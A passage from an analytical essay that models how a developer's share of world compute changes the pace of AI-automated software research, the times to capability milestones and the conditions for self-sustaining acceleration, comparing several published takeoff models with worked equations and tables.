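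As AI systems take over more of the research, a lab's compute will also increasingly determine how much research labour it has. Epoch AI expects that labs able to run more of the best AI systems could speed up their research and widen their lead, even if the ratio of their compute to other labs' stays the same.

### What would be a cleaner test?

Whitfill and Wu's panel of four labs covers compute and staff but not each lab's software progress. Labs could help fill this gap by recording, every few months, how much compute they need to train a model to a fixed standard. To isolate λ, researchers would also need a change in research effort that is unrelated to how well the lab is doing. Otherwise, they couldn't separate the effect of compute on progress from the effect of progress on compute, since success brings in money for more compute.

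A sudden change in one lab's compute would be more informative than a steady difference between labs, but it would have to be large. The data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX equals only 24% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If nothing else changed, Anthropic's pace would rise by about 11% with an exponent of 0.5 and by 24% with an exponent of 1. The index normally rises by 7 points in six months, and over that period the two exponents would give results less than one point apart. The added chips would also come without added human researchers, so the result would again mainly concern experiments.

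The best test would probably use AI agents. A lab could give isolated groups of agents the same starting code and different compute budgets, then time how long each group took to reach the same improvement. Each budget would cover both running the agents and running their experiments. Every group would have to make equally difficult progress, because they would all start and finish at the same point, and this removes the problem of the steady lag. If ten times the budget made a group 6.3 times as fast, for example, the total exponent would be 0.8. SkyPilot's test with 16 chips was roughly like this, but it used a single agent and varied only the number of chips. Some groups would have to be very large, because the exponent probably falls as more agents duplicate one another's work.

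## When does a model already assume one firm's compute?

The factor s^λ corrects models that assume the whole world's compute, but some models don't. If a modeller starts from what one firm achieves with its own chips, the estimated pace already reflects the firm's limited compute. Multiplying by s^λ then counts that limit twice, so the estimate is wrong even if λ is known exactly.

### What the starting pace contains

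Let s₀ be the share of world compute behind a model's starting pace. For a firm with share s and equally good software, the correction is

**correction = (s / s₀)^λ**

Modellers set the starting pace in three ways, which differ in s₀.

Some models start with an absolute stock of computing power, calculate how many automated researchers it could run, and put that number into the equation. If the stock is the world's, s₀ = 1 and the estimate for a single firm needs the full correction, s^λ.

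Other models start from today's leading firm. They estimate how fast its software improves now and how much faster it would improve if AI systems replaced its researchers. They measure every input relative to that firm, so s₀ = s and the correction is 1. Only a firm of a different size needs a correction. With λ = 0.6, going from OpenAI's 10.9% of world compute at the end of 2025 to 30% would raise the pace by a factor of (0.3 / 0.109)^0.6 ≈ 1.8. Giving one developer all the world's chips would raise it by a factor of (1 / 0.109)^0.6 ≈ 3.8.

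A modeller can also start from how fast a whole research field's software improves and its workforce grows. The rate of software improvement has no definite s₀, because it reflects the work of many developers who learn from one another. A firm that could no longer learn from the others would progress more slowly, but the size of the slowdown would depend on its share of the field's research, which can be very different from its share of the world's chips.

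A firm with s = 0.15 and λ = 0.6 has s^λ = 0.15^0.6 ≈ 0.32. If a model already fitted to this firm gives a takeoff of eight months, multiplying the pace by 0.32 gives 8 / 0.32 = 25 months, which is about three times too long. This mistake applies the 15% share twice, simulating a firm with 2.25% of world compute. If the eight months had been based on the world's total compute, 25 months would be correct.

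### A model of one developer

Davidson and Houlden simulate a single AI developer. At the start, it replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person. Its compute stays constant from then on. They draw four parameters at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed-up, relative to software progress in 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
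| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in powers of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Their returns to research include only labour's contribution. The median is λ times labour's weight, divided by β, or 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2. Without labour's weight, it would be 2.4.

Davidson and Houlden reach their estimate of 1.2 for the returns through a chain of rough adjustments. In computer vision, each doubling of the number of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They double this to 2.8 because a more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's initial training. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements that only work on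 ever larger hardware. They then subtract 0.5 for the easy improvements that developers will have used up by about 2030. The reductions to 3 and 1.7 already allow for a fixed stock of chips, so lowering the returns again for that reason would count it twice.

The distance to the limits is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. They widen this gap of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six. They then add another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways to learn more efficiently than people do, such as better teaching material and algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints.

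A firm's size matters a little here. A firm with 1.6 million H100-equivalents could perform about 10^27 operations in a 90-day training run that used 20% of them at 40% of peak speed. To train an equally capable system with that budget, the firm would already need software ten times as efficient, which would be one power of ten closer to the limits.

In the simulation, each software doubling time is the previous one multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where r is Davidson and Houlden's labour-only figure. At the median values, the factor is 2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.97, so the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first. But r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits. Starting from 1.2, it passes 1 a sixth of the way to the limits, after about 1.8 powers of ten, and progress then slows.

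In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. The same amounts of progress fit into four months in 41% and 12% of the simulations. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to about 60% and 20% because they trust at most one significant figure. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, and they assume software and growing compute contributed equally to that pace. Three years of progress from software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software improvements.

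They also try a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, while the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes, at 59%. This version starts earlier, so it also assumes higher returns and more distant limits, which probably explain much of the increase.

### Whose compute is in the starting speed-up?

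Davidson and Houlden consider six kinds of evidence for the starting speed-up:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Ask AI researchers about the total gain from abundant research labour | 10 |
| Ask them about each source of the gain separately | 28 |
| Ask how much less compute would slow each person down | 21 |
| Use the AI 2027 forecasters' analysis of particular gains | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman AI researcher |
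| Imagine a laboratory with fewer and slower researchers | large, but no number |
| Apply a simple economic model | 15 |

One of the two AI 2027 figures is for a system less capable than the one in the simulation, and the other is for a more capable system. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, below most of these numbers, because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives.

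None of these methods uses the world's stock of chips. The economic model, for example, compares a developer's automated researchers with its existing staff, with experiment compute unchanged. It multiplies the 2.8-fold gain from having 30 times as many researchers by the 5.5-fold gain from faster thinking, for a total gain of about 15-fold. Compute appears in the underlying equation, but Davidson and Houlden hold it constant and set the remaining constants from the initial growth rate, so the simulation runs without a figure for how many chips the developer has.

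The developer does need enough chips to run all the researchers it is supposed to have. A developer with 1,000 human researchers would need to run the equivalent of 900,000 researchers. By the earlier estimate, a firm with 10% of world compute could run 1.5–4.5 million on 5–10% of its chips. If fast copies need three times as much compute per token, that falls to 0.5–1.5 million, which may or may not be enough.

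If the firm could run only a third of the required copies, it would keep (1/3)^0.3 ≈ 72% of the starting speed-up, so the median speed-up would fall from 8 to 5.8. This is the right correction for a chip shortage because the shortage reduces only the number of researchers and leaves the firm's experiment compute unchanged.

Multiplying by s^λ would cut the speed-up much further. With λ = 0.6, the results would be:

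| Share s | s^λ | Median of 8 becomes | Range of 2–32 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 3.9 | 0.97–15.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 3.0 | 0.76–12.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.32 | 2.6 | 0.64–10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50–8.0 |

In about 16% of simulations, the 15% firm would have a speed-up below 1, meaning that it progressed more slowly with automated researchers than with the human staff they replaced. Someone who looked only at the median of 2.6 could easily miss the error, because 2.6 is still inside the original range. That range covers a factor of 16, while the mistake lowers the speed-up by a factor of 3.1.

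The effect on the headline results would still be large. As a rough check, suppose the pace stays constant after the starting speed-up. Compressing three years of overall progress into one then requires a speed-up of at least 6. About 60% of Davidson and Houlden's draws are that high, but only about 19% would be after multiplication by 0.32, because the original draw would have to be above 6 / 0.32 ≈ 19. Compressing ten years into one requires a speed-up of 20, which 17% of the original draws reach and none of the reduced draws do. In the full model, strong acceleration could still compress ten years into one in a few cases.

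This check comes surprisingly close to the published 57% and 18%, partly because acceleration in some simulations offsets slowing in others. It also suggests that much of the main result comes from the starting speed-up.

### The 2023 compute-centric model

Davidson's earlier model, which he built in 2023 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses the world's compute. He built it mainly to study the period before full automation. In this model, takeoff lasts from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by how much people earned from them in 2020, until it could take over all of them. Davidson guesses that training AI that can do all of these tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20%, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times possible.

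The model simulates how long developers take to close this gap. They spend more on training, hardware researchers make chips cheaper, and software researchers make each operation more useful. AI gradually takes over parts of this work, which speeds up both kinds of research and the wider economy. In Davidson's central scenario, takeoff would last about five years, compared with about 12 without the effects of automation. In 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters, the median takeoff lasts about three years. The loss from running research in parallel is the third most important parameter, after the compute needed to train fully general AI and the size of the gap.

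In this model the stock of chips keeps growing, so unlike the Davidson and Houlden model, it does not describe a software-only takeoff. It uses world totals in two places that matter for a single firm. First, the budget for the largest training run is world spending on AI compute multiplied by the fraction that goes to that run. Once investors recognize AI's value, that fraction triples each year, and within a few years one run uses about 10% of the world's compute. Second, AI systems working on software research can use up to about 20% of the world's compute.

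A firm with 15% of the world's chips could not supply that 20%, even if it used all of them for software research. If it used a fifth of them, that would be 3% of the world's chips (0.2 × 0.15), or 15% of the model's input. With Davidson's λ of 0.7, software research at a given level of software would then run at 0.15^0.7 ≈ 27% of the model's pace.

A modeller should lower the fractions for the largest training run and for software research, and leave the rest of the world as it is. Multiplying the length of the whole takeoff by 1 / 0.27 ≈ 3.8 would be wrong, because the model also includes hardware research and economic growth, which depend on AI use throughout the world, and a firm with few chips still benefits when chips get cheaper.

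The full *Takeoff speeds report* also counts AI systems in absolute numbers. For each date, its model has figures for how much computing power exists and how much one system needs. These give, for example, the first year when the world could run 10 billion fully general AI systems. A firm with 15% of the compute could run 1.5 billion of them that year.

The result is different if we count from the date when a developer finishes training such a system. Davidson assumes that training takes 10^36 operations and running one copy takes 10^16 a second, both with 2020 algorithms. A developer that finished the training run in 100 days would have enough chips to run about 12 trillion copies afterwards (10^36 / (8.64 × 10^6 × 10^16) ≈ 1.2 × 10^13). Davidson's own estimate is about 10 trillion. A developer with a small share of the world's compute would finish training later, but if its training run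 also took 100 days, it could still run roughly 12 trillion copies or more.

Today, the model's assumptions about software progress probably matter more than its use of world compute. Davidson assumed that human researchers would double the efficiency of training algorithms every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, because most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. A more recent estimate is 4.5 months, which is about 6.7 times as fast. That difference is larger than the factor of 3.8 for the 15% firm.

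### Starting from the whole field

Chan and colleagues set the initial pace of software progress to match the recent doubling time for training efficiency, 4.5 months, so they don't need to count copies. They write research effort as E = kA, where k depends partly on the number of chips. The pace then contains k^λ, which they absorb into a constant c, chosen so that the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months. Their separate estimate of 20 million automated researchers doesn't affect the pace.

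If they had used that number, their λ of 1.40 would have produced an absurd result. Going from 2,000 human researchers (a round number for illustration) to 20 million automated ones would make progress 10,000^1.40 ≈ 400,000 times as fast. Instead, they assume no initial jump, so fully automated research begins at today's pace. This is much more cautious than Davidson and Houlden, who assume that software has recently doubled every three months and divide that by 8, which gives about 11 days. Davidson and Houlden's doublings are smaller, though, because they get the three months by halving a six-month doubling time for training efficiency, on the grounds that a more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy.

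Multiplying Chan and colleagues' pace by 0.32 would lengthen the first doubling from 4.5 months to 14, and the time until progress is ten times as fast from 17 months to 53. This would mean that a firm that had kept up with the field became three times slower on the day it automated its research, although it had lost no chips.

The knowledge a firm gets from other developers may justify a smaller correction. Suppose a firm does 30% of the field's research, an invented figure, and then has to work entirely alone. With λ = 0.6, it would keep 0.3^0.6 ≈ 49% of the field's pace. The first doubling would take about nine months and the tenfold acceleration about 35 months. The 30% is a share of AI research, which could be much larger than the firm's share of chips.

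The same correction could apply to Davidson and Houlden. They multiply one developer's speed-up by a pace of software progress derived from estimates for the whole field. If the developer stopped learning from everyone else, the median speed-up of 8 would mean progress at about 3.9 times the field's old pace. That figure is probably too low, because rivals would still publish some of their work and release models that the leading firm could study.

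## How much later would each capability milestone arrive?

At any software level, a firm with share s progresses s^λ times as fast as a developer with all the world's compute. The time to reach a milestone is the sum of the times spent at each level along the way.

### One factor for every interval

Ord calculates the time to reach a given level by dividing each small gain by the pace at that level and summing the results. For the basic equation, the time from software level A₁ to A₂ is

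t = ∫ dA / [δ · (sC)^λ · A^(1+λ−β)], from A₁ to A₂

In a software-only takeoff s and C are constant, so s^λ comes out of the integral:

**t(s) = s^(−λ) · t(1)**

Here t(1) is the time the same gain takes with all the world's compute. With λ = 0.6, a firm with a tenth of that compute takes 0.1^(−0.6) ≈ 4.0 times as long to complete both the first doubling of A and the tenth doubling.

The result doesn't depend on how the pace varies with A, provided that a smaller share lowers the pace by the same factor at every level. Ord also considers a pace proportional to A · log A, which makes growth faster than exponential but never infinite in finite time. The factor s^λ comes out of that integral too. If software improvements suddenly became much harder to find at A = 50, both developers would slow down there, and the smaller one would still take four times as long.

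### An illustration in months

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and suppose the first doubling of software takes one month with all the world's compute. These values make an illustration, not a forecast. The exponent on A is then 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the time to multiply the software level by G is

t = s^(−0.6) · (1 − G^(−0.1)) / (1 − 2^(−0.1)) months

The denominator is about 0.067, so that the first doubling takes one month at s = 1. A 100-fold gain at s = 1 then takes (1 − 0.631) / 0.067 ≈ 5.5 months. The other entries are calculated the same way.

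| Share s | Stretch, s^(−0.6) | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.1 months | 5.5 months | 7.4 months |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.9 | 29.7 |

The ratio between any two rows is the same at every milestone, but the gap in months grows. The 10% firm reaches the 10-fold gain 9 months later than the developer with all the world's compute, the 100-fold gain 16 months later and the 1,000-fold gain 22 months later. If both started on 1 January 2028, the developer with all the world's compute would reach the 1,000-fold gain in mid-August 2028 and the 10% firm would reach it in June 2030.

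Even the slowest row is fast by historical standards. A 100-fold gain in software lets the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But the 10% firm's first doubling takes 4.0 months, only slightly less than the recent 4.5-month doubling time for training efficiency, so in this illustration automation would barely speed up the firm's research at first.

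Each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so the formula gives an infinite software level after 14.9 months at s = 1 and after 59 months at s = 0.1. Ord treats such infinities as a sign that the equation must fail before then. The table's last column is already halfway to the time of the infinity, which is a reason not to extend the table much further.

Changing the first doubling time would multiply every entry by the same factor, so the ratios would change only if the exponent did. For a total exponent between 0.5 and 0.8, the range that seemed most reasonable for the effect of compute share, the 10% firm would take 3.2 to 6.3 times as long as the whole world.

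Steps that take the same time at any share make the ratio smaller. Suppose each tenfold gain also required a three-month training run, during which nothing else improved. The 1,000-fold gain would then take nine months longer at any share, or 16.4 months at s = 1 and 38.7 months at s = 0.1, and the ratio would fall from 4.0 to 2.4. This assumption is too pessimistic, since research can continue during a training run, but a fixed wait does slow the faster developer by a larger proportion.

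### Smaller training runs cause a second delay

So far the comparison has been between equal software levels. But whether a model reaches a milestone such as outperforming the best human experts depends on the effective compute used to train it. With a tenth of the training compute, a firm needs software ten times as good to train an equally capable model.

Suppose a developer with all the world's compute reaches some milestone after a 100-fold software gain. A firm with share s then needs a gain of 100/s:

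| Share s | Software gain needed | Time to match the s = 1 developer's starting model | Time to the milestone | Relative to s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 0 | 5.5 months | 1 |
| 0.3 | 333-fold | 3.5 months | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 500-fold | 5.8 | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,000-fold | 12.2 | 29.7 | 5.4 |

The 10% firm reaches the milestone after 29.7 months, whereas a 100-fold gain would have taken it 21.9 months. It spends the first 12.2 months making its software ten times as good, which brings its models to the larger developer's starting level. It then needs another 17.4 months to reach the milestone, 3.2 times as long as the larger developer's 5.5 months.

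That ratio is below 4.0 because the two developers now have the same number of automated researchers. The 10% firm has a tenth of the chips but runs ten times as many copies on each. It is slower only because it has already used up the easier software improvements. Rewriting the basic equation in terms of effective compute gives the same answer. The time between two fixed levels of effective compute grows by a factor of s^(−β), which here is 0.1^(−0.5) ≈ 3.2.

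For early milestones, the slowdown can be larger than the cut in compute. A developer with all the world's chips doubles its starting effective compute in a month. The 10% firm needs a 20-fold software gain to reach the same level, which takes 15.4 months, so a tenfold cut in compute makes the milestone take about 15 times as long. With these values, the slowdown exceeds tenfold for any milestone below about 3.6 times the larger developer's starting effective compute. For later milestones, the initial gap is a smaller part of the total gain needed, and the slowdown is less than tenfold.

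The 12.2 months may also be too short. That figure holds only if the 10% firm's research is fully automated from the first day, but the firm starts with a weaker model than the larger developer did. If its model couldn't yet replace human researchers, people would have to make much of the first tenfold gain. At the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, a tenfold gain would take about 15 months (3.32 doublings × 4.5 months), and the milestone would arrive after 32.4 months.

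If the firm doubled the fraction of its chips used for training by shifting them from other uses, it would need a 500-fold gain instead of a 1,000-fold one. That would take 27.5 months, only about two months less, even if having fewer chips for research did not slow the research down. A firm that has already built an automated researcher with its own chips has already overcome the initial gap, so models that start from such a firm should not add the gap again.

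### When people still do part of the research

Ord points out that setting L = CA assumes that all labour is AI labour, which is not yet true anywhere. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. As long as people do part of the work, s^λ can't be factored out of the integral, because a firm with fewer chips doesn't have fewer people.

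Suppose two firms have the same human staff, but one has all the world's compute and the other has a tenth. At the start, the larger firm's AI systems do as much research as its staff, so its total labour is 1 + 1 = 2. The smaller firm's total is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. With λ = 0.6 and the same software, the smaller firm takes (2 / 1.1)^0.6 ≈ 1.4 times as long to make the next small software improvement. Once both firms' software has improved 100-fold, the totals are 101 and 11, and the smaller firm takes (101 / 11)^0.6 ≈ 3.8 times as long. A cut in compute therefore delays early milestones by less than the uniform factor of 4.0, and the slowdown approaches 4.0 only as the human contribution becomes negligible.

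In this example, AI labour can freely replace human labour. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on long tasks, assumes the opposite in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In its model, AI systems can do a fraction f of research tasks and people must do the rest. If the automated tasks take almost no time, Amdahl's law gives a research labour speed-up of 1 / (1 − f), which is 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as software improves, but never reaches 1.

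In such a model, running fewer copies matters little, because the tasks humans still do limit the pace of labour. Less compute still means fewer experiments. It may also mean a less capable model and so a lower f, and a given drop in f matters more the closer f is to 1. Falling from 0.90 to 0.89 cuts a firm's labour speed-up from 10 to 9.1, while falling from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts it from 100 to 50. METR's model took about 15 hours to put together, and its author warns that some of its assumptions may change, so the predicted date deserves less weight than the comparison.

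A third treatment leaves out software-only takeoff. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. In their model, spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast, each time-horizon milestone would take twice as long to reach, and if compute stopped growing, the horizon would stop growing too.

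In this kind of model, steadily growing compute produces a constant lag, as in the earlier comparison of today's labs. If everyone's compute tripled each year, a firm with a tenth as much would be about 25 months behind (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years). The evidence doesn't show when this constant lag would change to the growing delays of a takeoff on fixed compute. Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental support as limited, and they study years before AI did much of the research.

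### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, a more detailed model that the AI 2027 forecasters released in December 2025, covers both partial and full automation. It simulates one leading AI project with its own chips and staff, so its milestone dates don't need to be adjusted by a further factor of s^λ.

The model defines five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the project's entire coding staff |
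| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the project's best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, and fully automate AI research |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

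The first three milestones concern AI research. The last two depend on a translation from research ability to general ability that the developers call very rough.

The project divides its chips in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running automated coders. As effective compute rises, AI systems can do a growing fraction of coding tasks. METR explains that, by default, the curve for this fraction would level off at 105%. Because the curve passes 100%, coding reaches full automation at a definite capability level, unlike research in METR's own model. Human and AI coders split the remaining tasks in whatever way gets the most work done.

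The model then combines coding labour L with experiment compute K:

X = [α · (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponents penalise each input, so doubling coding labour multiplies its effective amount by only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4, and doubling experiment compute multiplies its effective amount by 2^0.65 ≈ 1.6. Because ρ is negative, experiments limit how much extra coders can help. The developers are very unsure where that limit lies, and their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201.

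Research effort is X multiplied by research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile counts as 3.7 times as good as the median researcher. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, and their taste improves as effective compute grows. Research effort raises software efficiency, and as in the basic equation, further gains get harder as efficiency rises.

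At the median settings, taste doesn't improve quite fast enough to sustain acceleration on its own. Each doubling of effective compute improves taste by about 19% (2^0.248 ≈ 1.19), but each doubling of software efficiency makes further gains about 24% harder (2^0.315 ≈ 1.24). If taste were the only source of improvement, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, successive doublings get faster.

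These settings allow a rough calculation of what a tenfold cut in compute would do after full automation. Compare two projects whose models have the same effective compute, and so the same taste:

- When experiments are the bottleneck, a tenth of the experiment compute makes each step take 10^0.65 ≈ 4.5 times as long.
- The smaller project's software must be ten times as efficient to match the larger project's model, so further improvements are 10^0.315 ≈ 2.1 times as hard.
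- Together, the smaller project takes 4.5 × 2.1 ≈ 9.2 times as long between milestones.

If coding labour were the bottleneck instead, the first factor would be 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 and the total about 6.5. Both totals are well above the 3.2 that the basic equation gives for developers with equal effective compute, mainly because better software doesn't replace the missing experiment compute in the AI Futures Model, whereas in the basic equation it lets the smaller firm run as many researchers as its rival. The model therefore comes close to predicting a tenfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute.

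That may be too pessimistic. The values in the formula for X came from asking how human researchers would fare with much more or less compute or labour, so Davidson's doubts about the compute ceiling apply here too. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, shares one of these doubts. He expects projects with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs less compute, and the model omits this shift. With his settings, the chance of going from Automated Coder to Artificial Superintelligence is 26% in under one year and 43% in under three. His overall judgement raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because of this shift and partly because AI could also automate chip design and production.

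Runs of the model's public tool give some indirect evidence of how sensitive the model is to compute. With one setting for how quickly coding ability improves, the step from Automated Coder to Artificial Superintelligence took 2.7 years. With a slower setting, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040, and the same step took 4.2 years. When a developer of the model delayed the Automated Coder to about the same date by changing a different setting, the step took just as long. He attributes the longer step mainly to the project's compute growing more slowly by then, though he notes that changes in the efficiency of automated coding could also have contributed. The runs show that new chips still matter in this model after coding is fully automated, but they changed the growth of compute rather than a firm's share of it.

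### What if compute keeps growing?

During a takeoff lasting two and a half years, the stock of chips would grow unless something stopped chip production. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. It puts growth in compute spending at about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, whose spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because the price per unit changes, but growth of roughly threefold a year is a reasonable case to try.

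If all compute triples each year and every firm keeps its share, the pace at a given software level rises by a factor of 3^0.6 ≈ 1.9 a year with λ = 0.6. The research that would take t₀ months on fixed compute then takes

t = ln(1 + g · t₀) / g, where g = 0.6 · ln 3 / 12 ≈ 0.055 per month

For the 1,000-fold software gain in the earlier illustration, this gives:

| Share s | Fixed compute | Compute tripling yearly | Ratio to s = 1, fixed | Ratio to s = 1, tripling |
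|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 months | 6.2 months | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 19.6 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 29.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

New chips help the slower firm more because more of them arrive before it finishes. The developer with all the world's compute finishes after 6.2 months with 1.8 times its original compute, while the 10% firm finishes after 17.6 months with five times what it started with.

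The leading firm's share may also grow. In Dean's forecast, the world's compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's grows 3.4-fold. If a 10% firm's compute grew at the higher rate, the firm would make the 1,000-fold gain in 16.9 months and would then hold about 18% of the world's compute. A developer with all the world's compute, growing at the lower rate, would take 6.5 months, so the 10% firm would take 2.6 times as long.

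Compute growth also reduces the second delay, because larger training runs replace some of the software gain a firm would otherwise need. If everyone's compute triples yearly, the milestone that needs 100 times the starting effective compute arrives after about 4.5 months at s = 1 and 15.7 months at s = 0.1. The 10% firm therefore takes 3.5 times as long, down from 5.4 times without compute growth. By then its chips have multiplied 4.2-fold, so its software needs to be only about 240 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 1,000 times.

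## Does self-sustaining acceleration require a minimum amount of compute?

A firm with few chips takes longer to reach each milestone, but its progress might still accelerate on its own. There could be a minimum size below which the feedback loop is too weak, so that a small firm's software improves more and more slowly while a large firm's improves faster and faster. The basic equation has no such minimum. Some richer models do, though it is often small or applies to chips and software combined.

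### Why the compute share drops out

Software progress accelerates if the growth rate of A rises as A rises. Dividing the basic equation by A gives that growth rate:

**(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · (sC)^λ · A^(λ−β)**

Taking logarithms separates compute from software:

ln(growth rate) = ln δ + λ · ln(sC) + (λ − β) · ln A

This is a straight line in ln A with slope λ − β. A larger share of compute raises the line but doesn't change its slope. The growth rate therefore rises with A whenever λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1. This condition for self-sustaining acceleration is the same for a developer with all the world's chips as for one with a thousandth of them.

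A firm can meet the condition and still improve its software very slowly. The table uses the values from the earlier illustration: λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a first doubling of one month at s = 1. The growth rate doubles once software has improved 1,024-fold, because 1,024^0.1 = 2.

| Share s | H100-equivalents | First doubling of software | Time until the growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 1 month | 7.5 months |
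| 0.1 | 1.6 million | 4.0 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 16 months | 10 years |
| 0.001 | 16,000 | 5.3 years | 39 years |

The firm with 16,000 chips has self-sustaining acceleration in the technical sense, but its staff would hardly notice within their careers.

Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. If β were 0.667, r would be 0.9, and each doubling would take about 5% longer than the one before. A developer with all the world's compute and a first doubling of one month would still make a 1,000-fold gain in about 12 months. The firm with 10% of the compute and r = 1.2, whose progress accelerates, would take 30 months. Ord similarly argues that a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerous even if the pace never rose further.

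### How large are the returns to research?

Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models (central estimate 1.89), 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision (central estimate 1.26), and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

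Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with an approximate interval from 0.53 to 1.12. The calculation from OpenAI's recent growth gave 0.96.

Chan and colleagues give reasons the estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew quickly during the years the estimates cover, which may have inflated r, as it can inflate λ. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and the extra value of more capable researchers, which would make r too low, especially if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one. Davidson and Houlden add both factors to their estimates.

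The estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both. The growth of compute seems the most serious problem with these estimates, since a software-only takeoff would not have that growth. The value of r could plausibly be below 1 or somewhat above it.

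### Adding experiments

Experiments also need chips, which might seem to bring the compute share back into the condition. With the earlier exponents, a on research labour and b on experiment compute, a firm's growth rate is proportional to

s^(a+b) · A^(a−β)

The exponent on A still doesn't contain s. It contains a but not b, because better software gives the firm more researchers but no more chips for experiments. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, the exponent becomes a + b − β. With a = b = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the returns are 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 without this reduction and 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4 with it, for firms of any size.

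The constant-elasticity formula gives a similar result, except that acceleration can now stop as labour outgrows experiments. When it stops depends on the ratio of labour to experiment compute, and s cancels out of that ratio. With equal weights, ρ = −0.2, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, progress accelerates only while labour accounts for more than 0.25 / 0.6 ≈ 42% of the combined effect of the two inputs. If the inputs start out equal, labour's part falls to 42% once the ratio has risen 5.4-fold, at A = 5.4. A firm with 10% of the world's compute therefore stops accelerating at the same software level as a developer with all of it, but takes four times as long to get there.

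The ratio does depend on s if only own-scale experiments count. The 10% firm then has as many experiments as the larger developer but a tenth of the researchers sharing them, so it starts with a ratio of 0.1 and keeps accelerating until A reaches 54. Having fewer chips therefore postpones the bottleneck.

### When people still do some of the research

Compute matters more directly when AI researchers work alongside a fixed human staff. Let H be the staff's research labour and X the AI labour, which is proportional to sCA. If the two are interchangeable, the growth rate of software is proportional to

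(H + X)^λ · A^(−β)

A 1% improvement in software raises X by 1%, but it raises total labour by only X/(H + X) of 1%. The growth rate therefore rises only if λ · X/(H + X) is above β, which means

**X/H > 1/(r − 1)**

| Returns to research r | AI labour needed, relative to human labour |
|---|---|
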